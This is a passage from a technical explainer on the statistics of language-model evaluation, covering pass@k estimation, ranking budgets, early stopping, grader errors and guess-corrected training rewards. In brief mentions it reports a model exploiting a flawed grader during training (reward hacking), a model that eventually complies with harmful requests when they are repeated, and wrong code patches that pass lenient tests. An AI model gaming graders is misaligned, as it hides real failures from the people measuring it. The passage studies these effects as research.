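| 100 questions, 1 attempt each | 100 | 30 points | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
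| 100 questions, 8 attempts each | 800 | 11 points | 1.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 800 questions, 1 attempt each | 800 | 30 points | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |

Making eight times as many attempts at the same 100 questions barely reduces the error in the last column. Using the same computation on new questions cuts that error by nearly two-thirds, but it gives almost no information about any one question. The rates for individual questions determine which questions are solvable and which are useful for training.

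### How many trials gave stable model rankings

Hariri and colleagues studied the budget for ranking models on a fixed set of questions. They give every question its own Beta posterior and average the posterior means. For right-or-wrong marking with a uniform prior, a question with s correct answers in N trials has posterior mean m = (s + 1)/(N + 2), and the whole benchmark has

μ = average of m over the M questions

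σ² = (sum of m(1 − m) over the questions)/(M²(N + 3))

A trial here is one pass through all the questions. A Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta when marks have more than two levels, such as partial credit, and the formulas are similar. The score for comparing two models is the gap between their values of μ divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A score of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right, provided M is large enough for the posterior of the average to be close to normal.

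With a uniform prior, μ turns out to be a rescaled version of the plain average accuracy a:

μ = 1/(N + 2) + a × N/(N + 2)

Ranking by μ or by average accuracy therefore always gives the same order. The Bayesian version adds σ, which measures how far to trust that order.

The first test of the method used 11 simulated models, each a set of 30 biased coins, one per question, so the right ranking was known. Two of the models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%, a difference of 1.3 points. After 80 trials, these two were in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 trials, or 5,970 answers per model, and reaching 97.5% took 285 trials.

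The test on real models used four mathematics competitions, with 80 trials of each. It used the ranking of 11 models after all 80 trials as the reference, and measured how many trials it took for the ranking to match the reference and stop changing, averaged over 100,000 resamplings of the data.

| Competition | average accuracy (or μ) | best pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 trials | 69.5 trials |
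| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 trials | 48.5 trials |

On AIME 2025, the order of the models did not reliably settle within 80 trials. Unlucky runs took longer than average, with 78 trials on HMMT and 68 on BrUMO. When Hariri and colleagues raised the number of models to 20, the ranking did not settle in the worst-case runs for any of the four competitions. A rough ranking takes far fewer trials. After ten, the rank correlation with the reference was above 0.9 on all four competitions.

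The comparison gives average accuracy a built-in advantage over pass@k, because the reference order also ranks models by average accuracy. Pass@8 measures whether at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so it can validly rank two models differently. The experiment does show that pass@k is a noisy way to find out which model is more accurate.

The exact order is also hard to determine when some models are nearly tied. When Hariri and colleagues let models share a rank unless the data separated them with 95% confidence, their 20 models fell into 11 to 14 ranks, depending on the competition. For many purposes, allowing ties is better than running another hundred trials.

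Earlier results can reduce the number of new attempts needed. Another simulation used a model's old trials as the prior for its updated version. A few old trials improved the ranking when new ones were scarce, but a prior built from many old trials slowed the ranking's improvement as new data came in, because it kept pulling the estimates towards those of the old models.

### When stopping early is sound

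All the budgets so far assume that n was fixed beforehand. Stopping when the results look clear is natural in practice, but it can badly bias an estimate. If an experimenter samples until the first correct answer and reports one success in n attempts, the reported rate averages 0.26 when p = 0.1, because a lucky early success ends the experiment before failures can balance it. Sampling until the second success and reporting 1/(n − 1) removes this bias, though the estimate is still very noisy.

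The zero-success bound still holds under the common shortcut of stopping at the first success and giving up after 128 failures. The probability of reaching 128 failures is still (1 − p)¹²⁸, so the 2.3% bound applies to each abandoned question taken individually. The bound does not hold for a run of failures picked from a longer record after seeing the results. With p = 0.01, the chance that the first 299 attempts all fail is 5%, but the chance of 299 failures in a row somewhere in 1,000 attempts is about 37%.

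An experimenter who wants to be able to stop at any point needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each n, that *all* contain p with probability at least 95%. Because this guarantee covers all the intervals at once, the experimenter can stop at any of them, for any reason. Chang proves that an experimenter who waits until the whole interval lies below ε before declaring a practical zero has at most a 5% chance of declaring one wrongly.

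An interval that stays valid across repeated checks is wider. A crude way to build one for a few planned checks is to divide the 5% error probability equally between them. With checks after 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 attempts, each gets 1%, and the upper bound after 128 failures becomes 1 − 0.01^(1/128), or 3.5% instead of 2.3%.

For a whole benchmark, the bound from Colombi and colleagues lets one choose the number of attempts before seeing any results, because log(M/α)/n depends only on the number of questions M, the allowed error probability α and the number of attempts per question n. For 1,000 questions, the bound falls below 1% after 991 attempts at each, so one can then say with 95% confidence that every question still unsolved has a pass rate below 1%.

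Hariri and colleagues suggest a Bayesian alternative, which is to keep adding trials until the interval is as narrow as required. Once the prior is fixed, the posterior depends only on the attempts made and not on the reason for stopping, so checking it repeatedly doesn't invalidate it. But a poor prior makes its probabilities unreliable, and the 32-billion-parameter model's all-failed problems show how far off a uniform prior can be for hard questions. The number of attempts needed to reach a target width also varies widely between questions. Reducing the posterior's standard deviation to 5 points takes 17 attempts if they all fail and 97 if half succeed. Stopping after 17 failures is sensible if 5 points is precise enough, but 17 failures are too few to distinguish p = 0.05 from p = 0.001.

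None of these rules accounts for p changing as a model trains. Chang simulated probabilities that drifted towards zero and later recovered. A rule that stopped as soon as the probability came close to zero did so on 99.9% of these paths. Also requiring the value to stay stable over the following steps, with a narrow enough range of uncertainty, cut this to 10.7%. But on paths that did settle near zero, the extra conditions delayed the correct decision to stop from an average of 38 steps to 51.

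## Predicting success at more attempts than were sampled

Someone who has tested a model with 80 attempts per question may want to know how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. This matters for hard problems when a program can check many candidate solutions, and for safety because a determined user can repeat a harmful request until the model complies. When k is no larger than the number of attempts made, pass@k has an estimate that is right on average. For larger k, every estimate relies on an assumption about the questions that the model has rarely or never solved.

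### The unbiased estimator

The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed pass rate into its formula. With two correct attempts in eight and k = 4, this plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684.

The formula that Chen and colleagues used for Codex gives a higher number. It considers every way of choosing k of the n attempts already made, and counts the share of these groups that contain at least one correct attempt. If c of the n attempts are correct, this share is

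estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts from eight, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only wrong ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 15/70 = 0.786.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Any group of k attempts chosen without looking at the results is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so it contains a success with probability pass@k. The estimator averages over all such groups, which doesn't change the expected value.

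The plug-in estimate is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the record with replacement. The same failure can then be drawn twice, whereas a real second attempt might have succeeded. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, random errors in p̂ raise the average of (1 − p̂)ᵏ and so lower the average estimate of pass@k. If p is 0.25, the true pass@4 is 0.684, but the plug-in estimate from eight attempts averages 0.607.

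| Correct in eight | plug-in pass@4 | unbiased pass@4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.986 |

If p is 0.25 and two of eight attempts are correct, the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the unbiased estimate is too high. But a model with this pass rate fails all eight attempts 10% of the time, and both estimates are then 0. The unbiased estimator offsets those cases by giving higher values in the others. For a single question at p = 0.25, it is slightly less accurate than the plug-in estimator, with a root-mean-square error of 0.287 against 0.283. Its advantage appears in averages over many questions, where random errors largely cancel but bias does not.

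*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the estimator's exact variance:

variance = Σ wᵣ × [(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻ʳ − (1 − p)²ᵏ], summed over r = 1 to k

wᵣ = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)

The weight wᵣ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. With p = 0.25, n = 8 and k = 4, the standard error is 0.29, so a single estimate of 0.786 is very rough. When k = n there is only one group, and the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. If all eight attempts fail, the estimate is 0 for every k. The variance formula with p̂ = 0 also gives 0, which wrongly implies that the estimate is certain, as the normal approximation did for p itself.

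For pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). The plug-in estimate p̂ᵏ errs in the other direction here and overstates the model's reliability. With c = 2 correct attempts out of n = 8 and k = 2, the plug-in estimate is 0.063 and the unbiased estimate is 0.036.

### Why the method stops at k = n

Suppose we want to estimate pass@2, which equals 2p − p², from a single attempt at a question. The estimate consists of two numbers, one to report after a success and one after a failure, so its expected value is a straight line in p. Since pass@2 is a curve, no choice of the two numbers makes the estimate right on average for every p.

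The same argument works for any n. The expected value of an estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so n attempts can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@k when k is greater than n. For example, eight attempts can give an unbiased estimate of pass@8 but not of pass@9. Walder and Karkhanis trace the general result to a 1950 theorem by Kolmogorov.

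Adding more questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of a million questions and solves half of them. Its average pass@2 could be anywhere from 0.5, if it always solves the same half, to 0.75, if its pass rate on every question is 0.5. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that, with a fixed number of attempts per question, the results usually leave a range of possible values for pass@k at large k, however many questions there are.

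If a share q₀ of the questions fails all n attempts, the share still unsolved after k > n attempts lies between q₀^(k/n) and q₀. Koyluoglu's small Qwen3 model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of its mathematics problems. From this figure alone, the share unsolved after 64 attempts could be between 0.02% and 34.3%. Counting how many problems the model solved once, twice and so on narrows the range, but a single prediction generally requires an assumption about how pass rates are distributed across questions.

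### Exponential for each question, a power law for the benchmark

The probability that all k attempts at a single question fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. At p = 0.1, every 22 further attempts cut it by a factor of ten. For whole benchmarks, however, Brown and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls roughly as a power law, a × k⁻ᵇ, so each doubling of k multiplies it by 2⁻ᵇ. Once failures are rare, this quantity is almost equal to the share of questions still unsolved.

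Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential curves can average out to a power law. The calculation is short if the pass rates follow a Beta distribution, which has density

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)/B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the total probability 1. The share of questions still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᵏ just adds k to β, so

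share unsolved = B(α, β + k)/B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α) for large k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The exponent is α, the parameter that controls how many questions have pass rates near zero. β affects only the constant in front.

Three benchmarks with the same average pass rate of 0.5 show how much the distribution matters:

| Pass rates across questions | unsolved after 10 attempts | after 100 | after 1,000 |
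| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 0.5 | 0.1% | about 10⁻²⁸% | practically none |
| uniform, α = β = 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Beta with α = β = 0.5 | 17.6% | 5.6% | 1.8% |

After k attempts at every question, a model has solved nearly all those with p far above 1/k and hardly any with p far below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k. In the last row, 2.0% of the questions have a pass rate below 0.001, and 1.8% are unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Each question's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k, but the overall unsolved share falls slowly because the share of questions with p below 1/k shrinks slowly.

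Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law holds for any distribution of pass rates whose density behaves like C × p^(b−1) near zero, not only the Beta distribution. The negative log of the average success rate then approaches C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ as the number of attempts k grows. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law at large k implies a density of this form near zero. The rest of the distribution, including the proportion of easy questions, does not affect the exponent.

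The data were 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia models and 159 harmful requests that earlier researchers had put repeatedly to commercial and open models. In most cases the single-attempt success rates piled up near zero, as predicted. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. Its single-attempt success rates did not pile up near zero, and its average success rate rose faster than any power law allows, as the theory predicts.

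Whether a power law appears therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may have the distribution a power law requires because their designers include a range of difficulties, and because researchers are more likely to report striking curves. Neither reason guarantees that a new benchmark will have this distribution.

### Fitting the distribution instead of the curve

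Several of the same researchers then tested how well such curves can be predicted from limited data. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), they criticise two existing methods, including one of their own.

The most common method computes pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts, plots it on logarithmic axes, then fits a straight line and extends it to larger k. The errors in these points violate ordinary regression's assumptions that they are independent and equal in size. All the points come from the same counts of successes, so on one question any point determines the others. The errors also grow with k. At p = 0.01 with 100 attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 for pass@100.

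The line may also be fitted at values of k that are too small. Suppose the share of questions unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.25. The first term is larger at small k, but the second shrinks more slowly and dominates at large k. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.05% of questions will be unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 1.0%.

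In the experiments, the regression often predicted success rates above 100%, partly because of its formula. Kazdan and colleagues write the success rate as a power of k, which has no upper limit if it increases with k. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues explain applies to the negative log of the success rate. Its predictions can't exceed 100%, so it would have been a stronger baseline.

The second method, which Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed earlier, sorts the observed pass rates into bins. It then chooses a Beta distribution, rescaled to fit the highest observed rate, that puts the right share of questions in each bin. Binning avoids the problem that a standard density may be zero or infinite at an observed rate of exactly 0. But when Kazdan and colleagues tried the method on simulated questions with uniformly distributed pass rates, it put too much weight on pass rates near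 zero. On real data, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

Their replacement works directly with the counts. If pass rates follow a Beta distribution, the probability of s successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen question is

C(n, s) × B(α + s, β + n − s)/B(α, β)

This is the beta-binomial distribution. Multiplying these probabilities over all the questions gives the likelihood, and the fit consists of the α and β that make it largest. A question with no successes needs no special treatment, because zero is simply one of the possible counts. The prediction is then

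pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, the average pass rate is 0.25, and the model should fail all eight attempts on 37% of questions, compared with 10% if every question had a pass rate of 0.25. The fit therefore uses the number of questions with no correct attempts to estimate how widely the pass rates are spread. Pass@1,000 is 96.4% under this distribution, but it would be practically 100% if every question had a pass rate of 0.25.

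### More attempts for the hard questions

At large k, the model is almost certain to solve a question whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan and colleagues therefore divide the attempts unequally, giving each new one to the question with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favor of the question with the fewest attempts. A question that the model solves early gets no more attempts until the others have as many successes.

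For a large number of attempts n, Walder and Karkhanis give the variance of the pass@k estimate for one question as approximately

k² × p × (1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹/n

Kazdan and colleagues derive the ideal allocation, which minimises the total variance for a fixed number of attempts. Each question's share is proportional to √(p(1 − p)²ᵏ⁻¹), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For k = 100, a question with p = 0.005 should get nearly 5,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 0.1. The practical rule only approximates this allocation because nobody knows p beforehand. It also keeps returning to impossible questions, which get no attempts under the ideal allocation.

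Giving some questions more attempts than others doesn't distort the beta-binomial fit. Each choice of which question to attempt next depends only on earlier results, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β.

To test the whole method, Kazdan and colleagues used records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. In the main comparison, they gave each method 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per question on a set of 128, and compared its predictions with the results from all 10,000 attempts per question. The new method's predictions were the closest across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

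That comparison combines two changes, because only the new method used the unequal allocation. Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to isolate the effect of the allocation on the real data. A simulation with 64 questions and 256 attempts in total, predicting pass@1,000, does separate the two:

| Fitting method | error with equal allocation | error with more attempts for hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
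| Binned Beta | 17 points | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The errors are square roots of the published mean squared errors. Most of the gain came from the fit. But the simulated pass rates were uniform, and a uniform distribution is a Beta distribution, so the assumption behind the fit was guaranteed to hold. The unequal allocation helps most when a benchmark has many easy questions and a few very hard ones. If most questions are hard, there are few attempts to save on the easy ones, and the two allocations are nearly the same.

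### Using the other questions to estimate one

The fitted distribution also gives a better prior for individual questions than the uniform one. After s successes in n attempts, the posterior for a question is Beta(α + s, β + n − s), with mean

(α + s)/(α + β + n)

This is a weighted average of the question's own observed rate and the average rate of the whole set, with weight n/(n + α + β) on the question's own rate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme observed rates toward the set's average.

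| Correct in eight | observed rate | estimate with α = 0.5, β = 1.5 (average 25%) | estimate with α = 0.2, β = 3.8 (average 5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| 8 | 100% | 85% | 68% |

For a question with zero correct answers in eight attempts, the uniform prior gives an estimated pass rate of 10% on any benchmark. The fitted prior gives 5% on the easier benchmark and 1.7% on the harder one. If the pass rates follow the fitted distribution, shrinkage multiplies the expected squared error by n/(n + α + β). With eight attempts, this reduces the error by a fifth on the easier benchmark and a third on the harder one. The improvement is an average over questions, and shrinkage makes the estimate worse for a question the model can never solve.

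Predicting pass@k for one question requires averaging over its whole posterior. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, give the result in closed form:

pass@k = 1 − B(α + s, β + n − s + k)/B(α + s, β + n − s)

If all eight sampled attempts at a question from the easier benchmark fail, the predicted chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts is 71%. Putting the posterior mean pass rate of 5% into the ordinary formula would give 99.4%, which is far too high because the question's pass rate may well be much lower than 5%.

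Shrinkage may add little when predicting a total over many questions if there are already enough attempts. Hasan and colleagues used 24 short attempts at each of 57 olympiad-level problems to predict how many longer runs would succeed. Averaged over four models, the prediction error for the longest runs was 5.94 solved runs out of 171 without shrinkage and 5.92 with it.

### Where the predictions fail

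A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows, even if some questions are impossible. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the questions had p = 0.3 and the other half were impossible, so the true pass@k levels off at 50%. When every question got the same number of attempts, their method overestimated pass@k, and the error shrank slowly as the number of attempts grew. The error fell quickly when attempts were concentrated on the unsolved half.

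Kazdan and colleagues also tried a statistical model with a separate lump of probability at a pass rate of zero. This can represent impossible questions, but a run of failures still isn't enough to distinguish them from hard ones that 1,000 attempts would solve. Even the records of 10,000 attempts are too short to measure pass rates much below 0.0001. Companies with hundreds of millions of users need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude larger, and they can't be checked against Kazdan and colleagues' data.

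Pass rates may form clusters that no Beta distribution describes. Even with unlimited attempts at a fixed set of questions, the fit then converges to the best available Beta distribution, and its prediction can still be wrong. With few attempts, a bad fit may go unnoticed. If each question gets only one attempt, the likelihood depends only on the average α/(α + β), so the data contain no information about α alone, which sets the exponent. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* adds that sampling hard questions more often does not remove the need for an assumption about the distribution. Even a correct prediction can mislead when guessing can succeed, because pass@k counts lucky answers.

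None of these formulas applies when attempts build on earlier ones, such as when a model revises its earlier answer or repairs code after seeing error messages, or when an attacker adapts a request after each refusal.

Hasan and colleagues gave four models a budget of eight blocks of 200,000 tokens per problem, to spend on eight separate attempts or on fewer, longer ones in which the model criticised and revised its proof. They then used the success rate of single-block attempts to predict how many of the longer runs would succeed, treating each extra block as a fresh attempt. For runs that used all eight blocks, the root-mean-square error was 2.4 solved runs out of 171 for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

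To find out why, they gave the models a sketch of a valid solution, at most 25 words long, and measured how long each model took to turn the sketch into a proof. GPT-5.5 finished 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and only six more in the next seven blocks. If it had not finished after one block, it had probably not found the right idea, so another block was much like a new attempt. Opus 4.8 finished 113 in the first block and 153 by the eighth, so its unfinished work was often worth continuing. Including these measurements cut the prediction error from 7.2 to 2.9.

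Whether continuing works better than restarting depends on the model. When Hasan and colleagues compared the two choices after each block, always continuing did better than always restarting for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, but worse for GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark 1.2. The independent-attempts formula gives both choices the same value, so it can overstate the benefit of a longer run for one model and understate it for another.

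## Correct answers that come from luck or faulty grading

A model can be marked correct without solving the question. It may guess the answer, make two mistakes that cancel out, or give a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Each extra attempt is another chance for this to happen, so the problem is worse for pass@k than for a single-attempt score.

Let a be the probability that one attempt really solves the question, and g the probability that an attempt that doesn't solve it gets a correct mark anyway. If real solutions always pass, then

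p = a + (1 − a) × g

A model that can't solve the question has a = 0, so its pass rate is g and its pass@k is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

| Why a helpless model passes | g | pass@8 | pass@128 | pass@1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader accepts 1% of wrong answers | 1% | 7.7% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| Uniform guessing among 1,000 integers | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% | 64% |
| Uniform guessing among five options | 20% | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

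Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the middle row describes blind guessing at AIME problems.

In the top row, the grader's mistakes are spread randomly across attempts. Suppose the grader instead accepts every wrong answer on 1% of the questions and none on the others. Its error rate is the same, but a model that can't solve any of the questions scores 1% at every k. To predict how much pass@k overstates ability, we therefore need to know how the errors are distributed as well as how common they are.

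### False passes pile up on hard questions

The share of correct marks that go to wrong answers is (1 − a) × g/p, where a is the share of attempts that are correct, g is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, and p is the share of all attempts it marks correct. If the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, this share is about 1% when the model solves the question half the time, 50% when it solves it one time in a hundred, and 91% when it solves it one time in a thousand. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) applies the same reasoning to a series of attempts. Each failure makes it more likely that the question is hard, so a pass on a late attempt is more likely to be false than a pass on the first.

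In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues had experts re-mark mathematics answers that an automatic grader had passed. The experts rejected a larger share of the passing answers on questions that took more attempts to get a first pass: 28% when it took one or two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models given the same task showed the same trend but rejected at most about half as many answers.

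*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) examined the most doubtful passes, which were problems where the right answer turned up only once and was not the model's most common answer. The method was plainly wrong in 16% of these cases, another 8% depended on a diagram the model had not interpreted, and a further 16% contained a minor reasoning mistake. About a tenth of the solved problems had only one correct attempt. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had people read solutions step by step, and found that flawed solutions inflated pass@k more than measures that select one answer from the attempts.

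Stronger models also make such errors, but less often. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models of the time on 32 questions for which all of a weaker model's correct answers came from flawed reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had flawed reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25.

### How often graders err

Graders also reject correct answers. If a grader accepts a share f⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share f⁻ of correct ones, a model whose answers are correct with probability c has the pass rate

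p = f⁺ + (1 − f⁺ − f⁻) × c

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, a model that is always right scores 90% and one that is always wrong scores 10%. If the errors are random and their rates are known, one can recover the true fraction of correct answers, c, by subtracting the false positive rate f⁺ from the pass rate and dividing by 1 − f⁺ − f⁻, where f⁻ is the false negative rate.

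*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On a set of 500 competition problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A typical cause is that a program may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes" (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025). A language model grading the same 500 problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If the grader's false acceptances were independent across attempts, a model that was always wrong would have a 96% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. Unit tests for code also tend to be too lenient. For 28.5% of a sample of real software tasks, an attacker that kept revising its attempts found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

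Newer judge models still make mistakes, but when a judge and a strict program disagree, the judge is often right. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's verdicts with those of a strict program, and one of its authors settled 34 disagreements by hand without seeing either verdict. In 18 of them, the program had failed to recognise a correct answer. Six came from a faulty reference answer, and in the other ten the judge had accepted a response it should have rejected. Eight of those ten responses stopped mid-reasoning without giving a final answer.

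Grading errors are rarely random. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) treats them as systematic, and tests for them by rewording an answer without changing its meaning and checking whether the grader still accepts it. One of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures within groups of eight attempts at the same question. A correlation of 0 would mean that the failures are independent, and 1 would mean that the grader fails on all of a question's attempts or none of them. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the correlation. More attempts don't average out clustered errors. For example, if a grading program can't read the notation a model always uses for some answer, the model gets 0/8 or 0/800 on a question it solves every time.

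In training, the pattern of grading errors can matter more than their frequency. When researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of one model's training questions, it still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But when another grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to exploit this, and its real success rate ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

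### The probability that a model beats chance

Multiple-choice questions have an advantage here, because the pass rate of uniform guessing is known. With m options, g = 1/m, and solving the first formula for a gives the classical correction for guessing:

a = (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

For two correct attempts in eight with five options, this gives 0.05/0.8, or about 6%. For one correct attempt in eight, it gives a negative number. It also doesn't show how uncertain either estimate is.

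Schumann and Riezler calculate the probability that a question meets their criterion for solvability, a true pass rate above 1/m. Using the Beta posterior from a uniform prior, they define

P(solvable) = the posterior probability that p > 1/m

After s correct answers in G attempts, this equals the probability of getting at most s successes in G + 1 flips of a coin with bias 1/m. In the running example, that means at most two successes in nine flips with bias 0.2:

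0.134 + 0.302 + 0.302 = 0.738

Eight correct attempts in 32, the same observed rate, give 0.80. Two correct in 32 give only 0.03.

One test of whether the calculated probability reflects sound reasoning used 32 attempts at each question from AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics problems, sampled from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 judged the reasoning. As the number of correct attempts rose, the share of questions with at least one soundly reasoned attempt closely followed the calculated probability.

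Part of that rise occurs because more correct attempts give a question more chances to have a soundly reasoned one. If each correct attempt had a 30% chance of being soundly reasoned, whatever the question, a question with one correct attempt would have a sound one 30% of the time, and a question with ten would have at least one 97% of the time. But this can't explain why questions with one or two correct attempts hardly ever had a sound one.

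### Which questions teach the most

If the few correct attempts at a very hard question are mostly lucky, a model should learn little from imitating them. Schumann and Riezler tested this with Llama 2 7B on mathematical, medical and social questions:

1. They sampled 32 attempts at each training question and sorted the questions by the number of correct attempts.
2. From each bucket, they took 2,000 questions and one correct attempt at each.
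3. They trained a separate copy of the model to imitate each set of 2,000 attempts.
4. They measured how much each copy's accuracy improved on new questions, and repeated the experiment five times.

On all three datasets, the improvement rose steeply from the hardest bucket to a peak and then fell steadily as the questions got easier. A simple product describes this shape:

learning potential = share of wrong attempts × P(solvable)

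The first factor is high when the model can still learn from the question, and the second is high when the correct attempts are probably not due to luck. With five answer options and 32 attempts, the product of the two factors is highest at ten correct attempts, a pass rate of 31%.

Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, already gives a correct attempt an advantage equal to the share of wrong attempts. To turn this advantage into the learning potential, Schumann and Riezler multiply it by P(solvable). They do the same for the wrong attempts, so the advantages still sum to zero. With eight attempts and five options, a correct attempt gets:

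| Correct in eight | P(solvable) | Dr. GRPO advantage | after multiplying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | +0.875 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 0.74 | +0.75 | +0.55 |
| 3 | 0.91 | +0.625 | +0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | +0.5 | +0.49 |
| 6 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Without the change, a lone correct attempt gets the largest advantage, although it is the most likely to be a lucky guess.

### What the correction achieved

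Schumann and Riezler first used the probability to train a reward model, a small network that predicts whether an attempt is correct without seeing the reference answer. The usual training label is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. They replaced the 1 with P(solvable) and used about 3 million attempts at AQuA questions.

The reward models then had to pick the most soundly reasoned attempt from several with the same correct answer. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the new labels raised the share of sound picks on AQuA from 67.3% to 70.0%, compared with 47.0% for random picks. Across three datasets and two sizes of Llama 3, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.7 points. The new labels were worse for finding correct answers, and the smaller model's accuracy on AQuA fell from 66.3% to 63.1%. That makes sense, because the new labels give some correct attempts a low score. Schumann and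 Riezler suggest using the ordinary reward model to choose the answer and the modified one to choose the explanation.

The 1-billion-parameter model was trained by reinforcement learning on AQuA, with 32 attempts per question, and tested on AQuA and on multiple-choice versions of two other mathematics sets. In this table, "sound" means the share of correct answers whose reasoning GPT-4.1 approved.

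| Test set | Sound: untrained | Sound: Dr. GRPO | Sound: modified | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: Dr. GRPO | Accuracy: modified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | 47.0% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| MATH | 45.7% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.1% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 71.2% | 73.5% | 55.6% | 77.4% | 78.2% |

The modification improved reasoning by 1.3 to 3.7 points and accuracy by less than one point. On MATH, ordinary training raised accuracy by 17 points but barely changed the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

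Schumann and Riezler also trained Aya, an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images, to guess where or when a photograph was taken. When the training and test tasks were the same, the modification raised the share of sound reasoning from 50.2% to 55.2% for places and from 52.7% to 57.5% for years. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point.

The improvements were statistically significant in their permutation tests (p-values from 0.0008 to 0.025). These tests account for variation between the three training runs per method, but not for the choice of the 200 questions used to measure reasoning. For a single score near 60%, that choice alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing the methods on the same questions removes some of this error, but the small gains on individual test sets are still uncertain.

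Ordinary Dr. GRPO had a higher pass@4 during training, so the modified version traded some variety for more consistent answers. With more attempts per group, the modified version's gain in accuracy stayed about the same, while its gain in reasoning grew.

### Weaknesses of the correction

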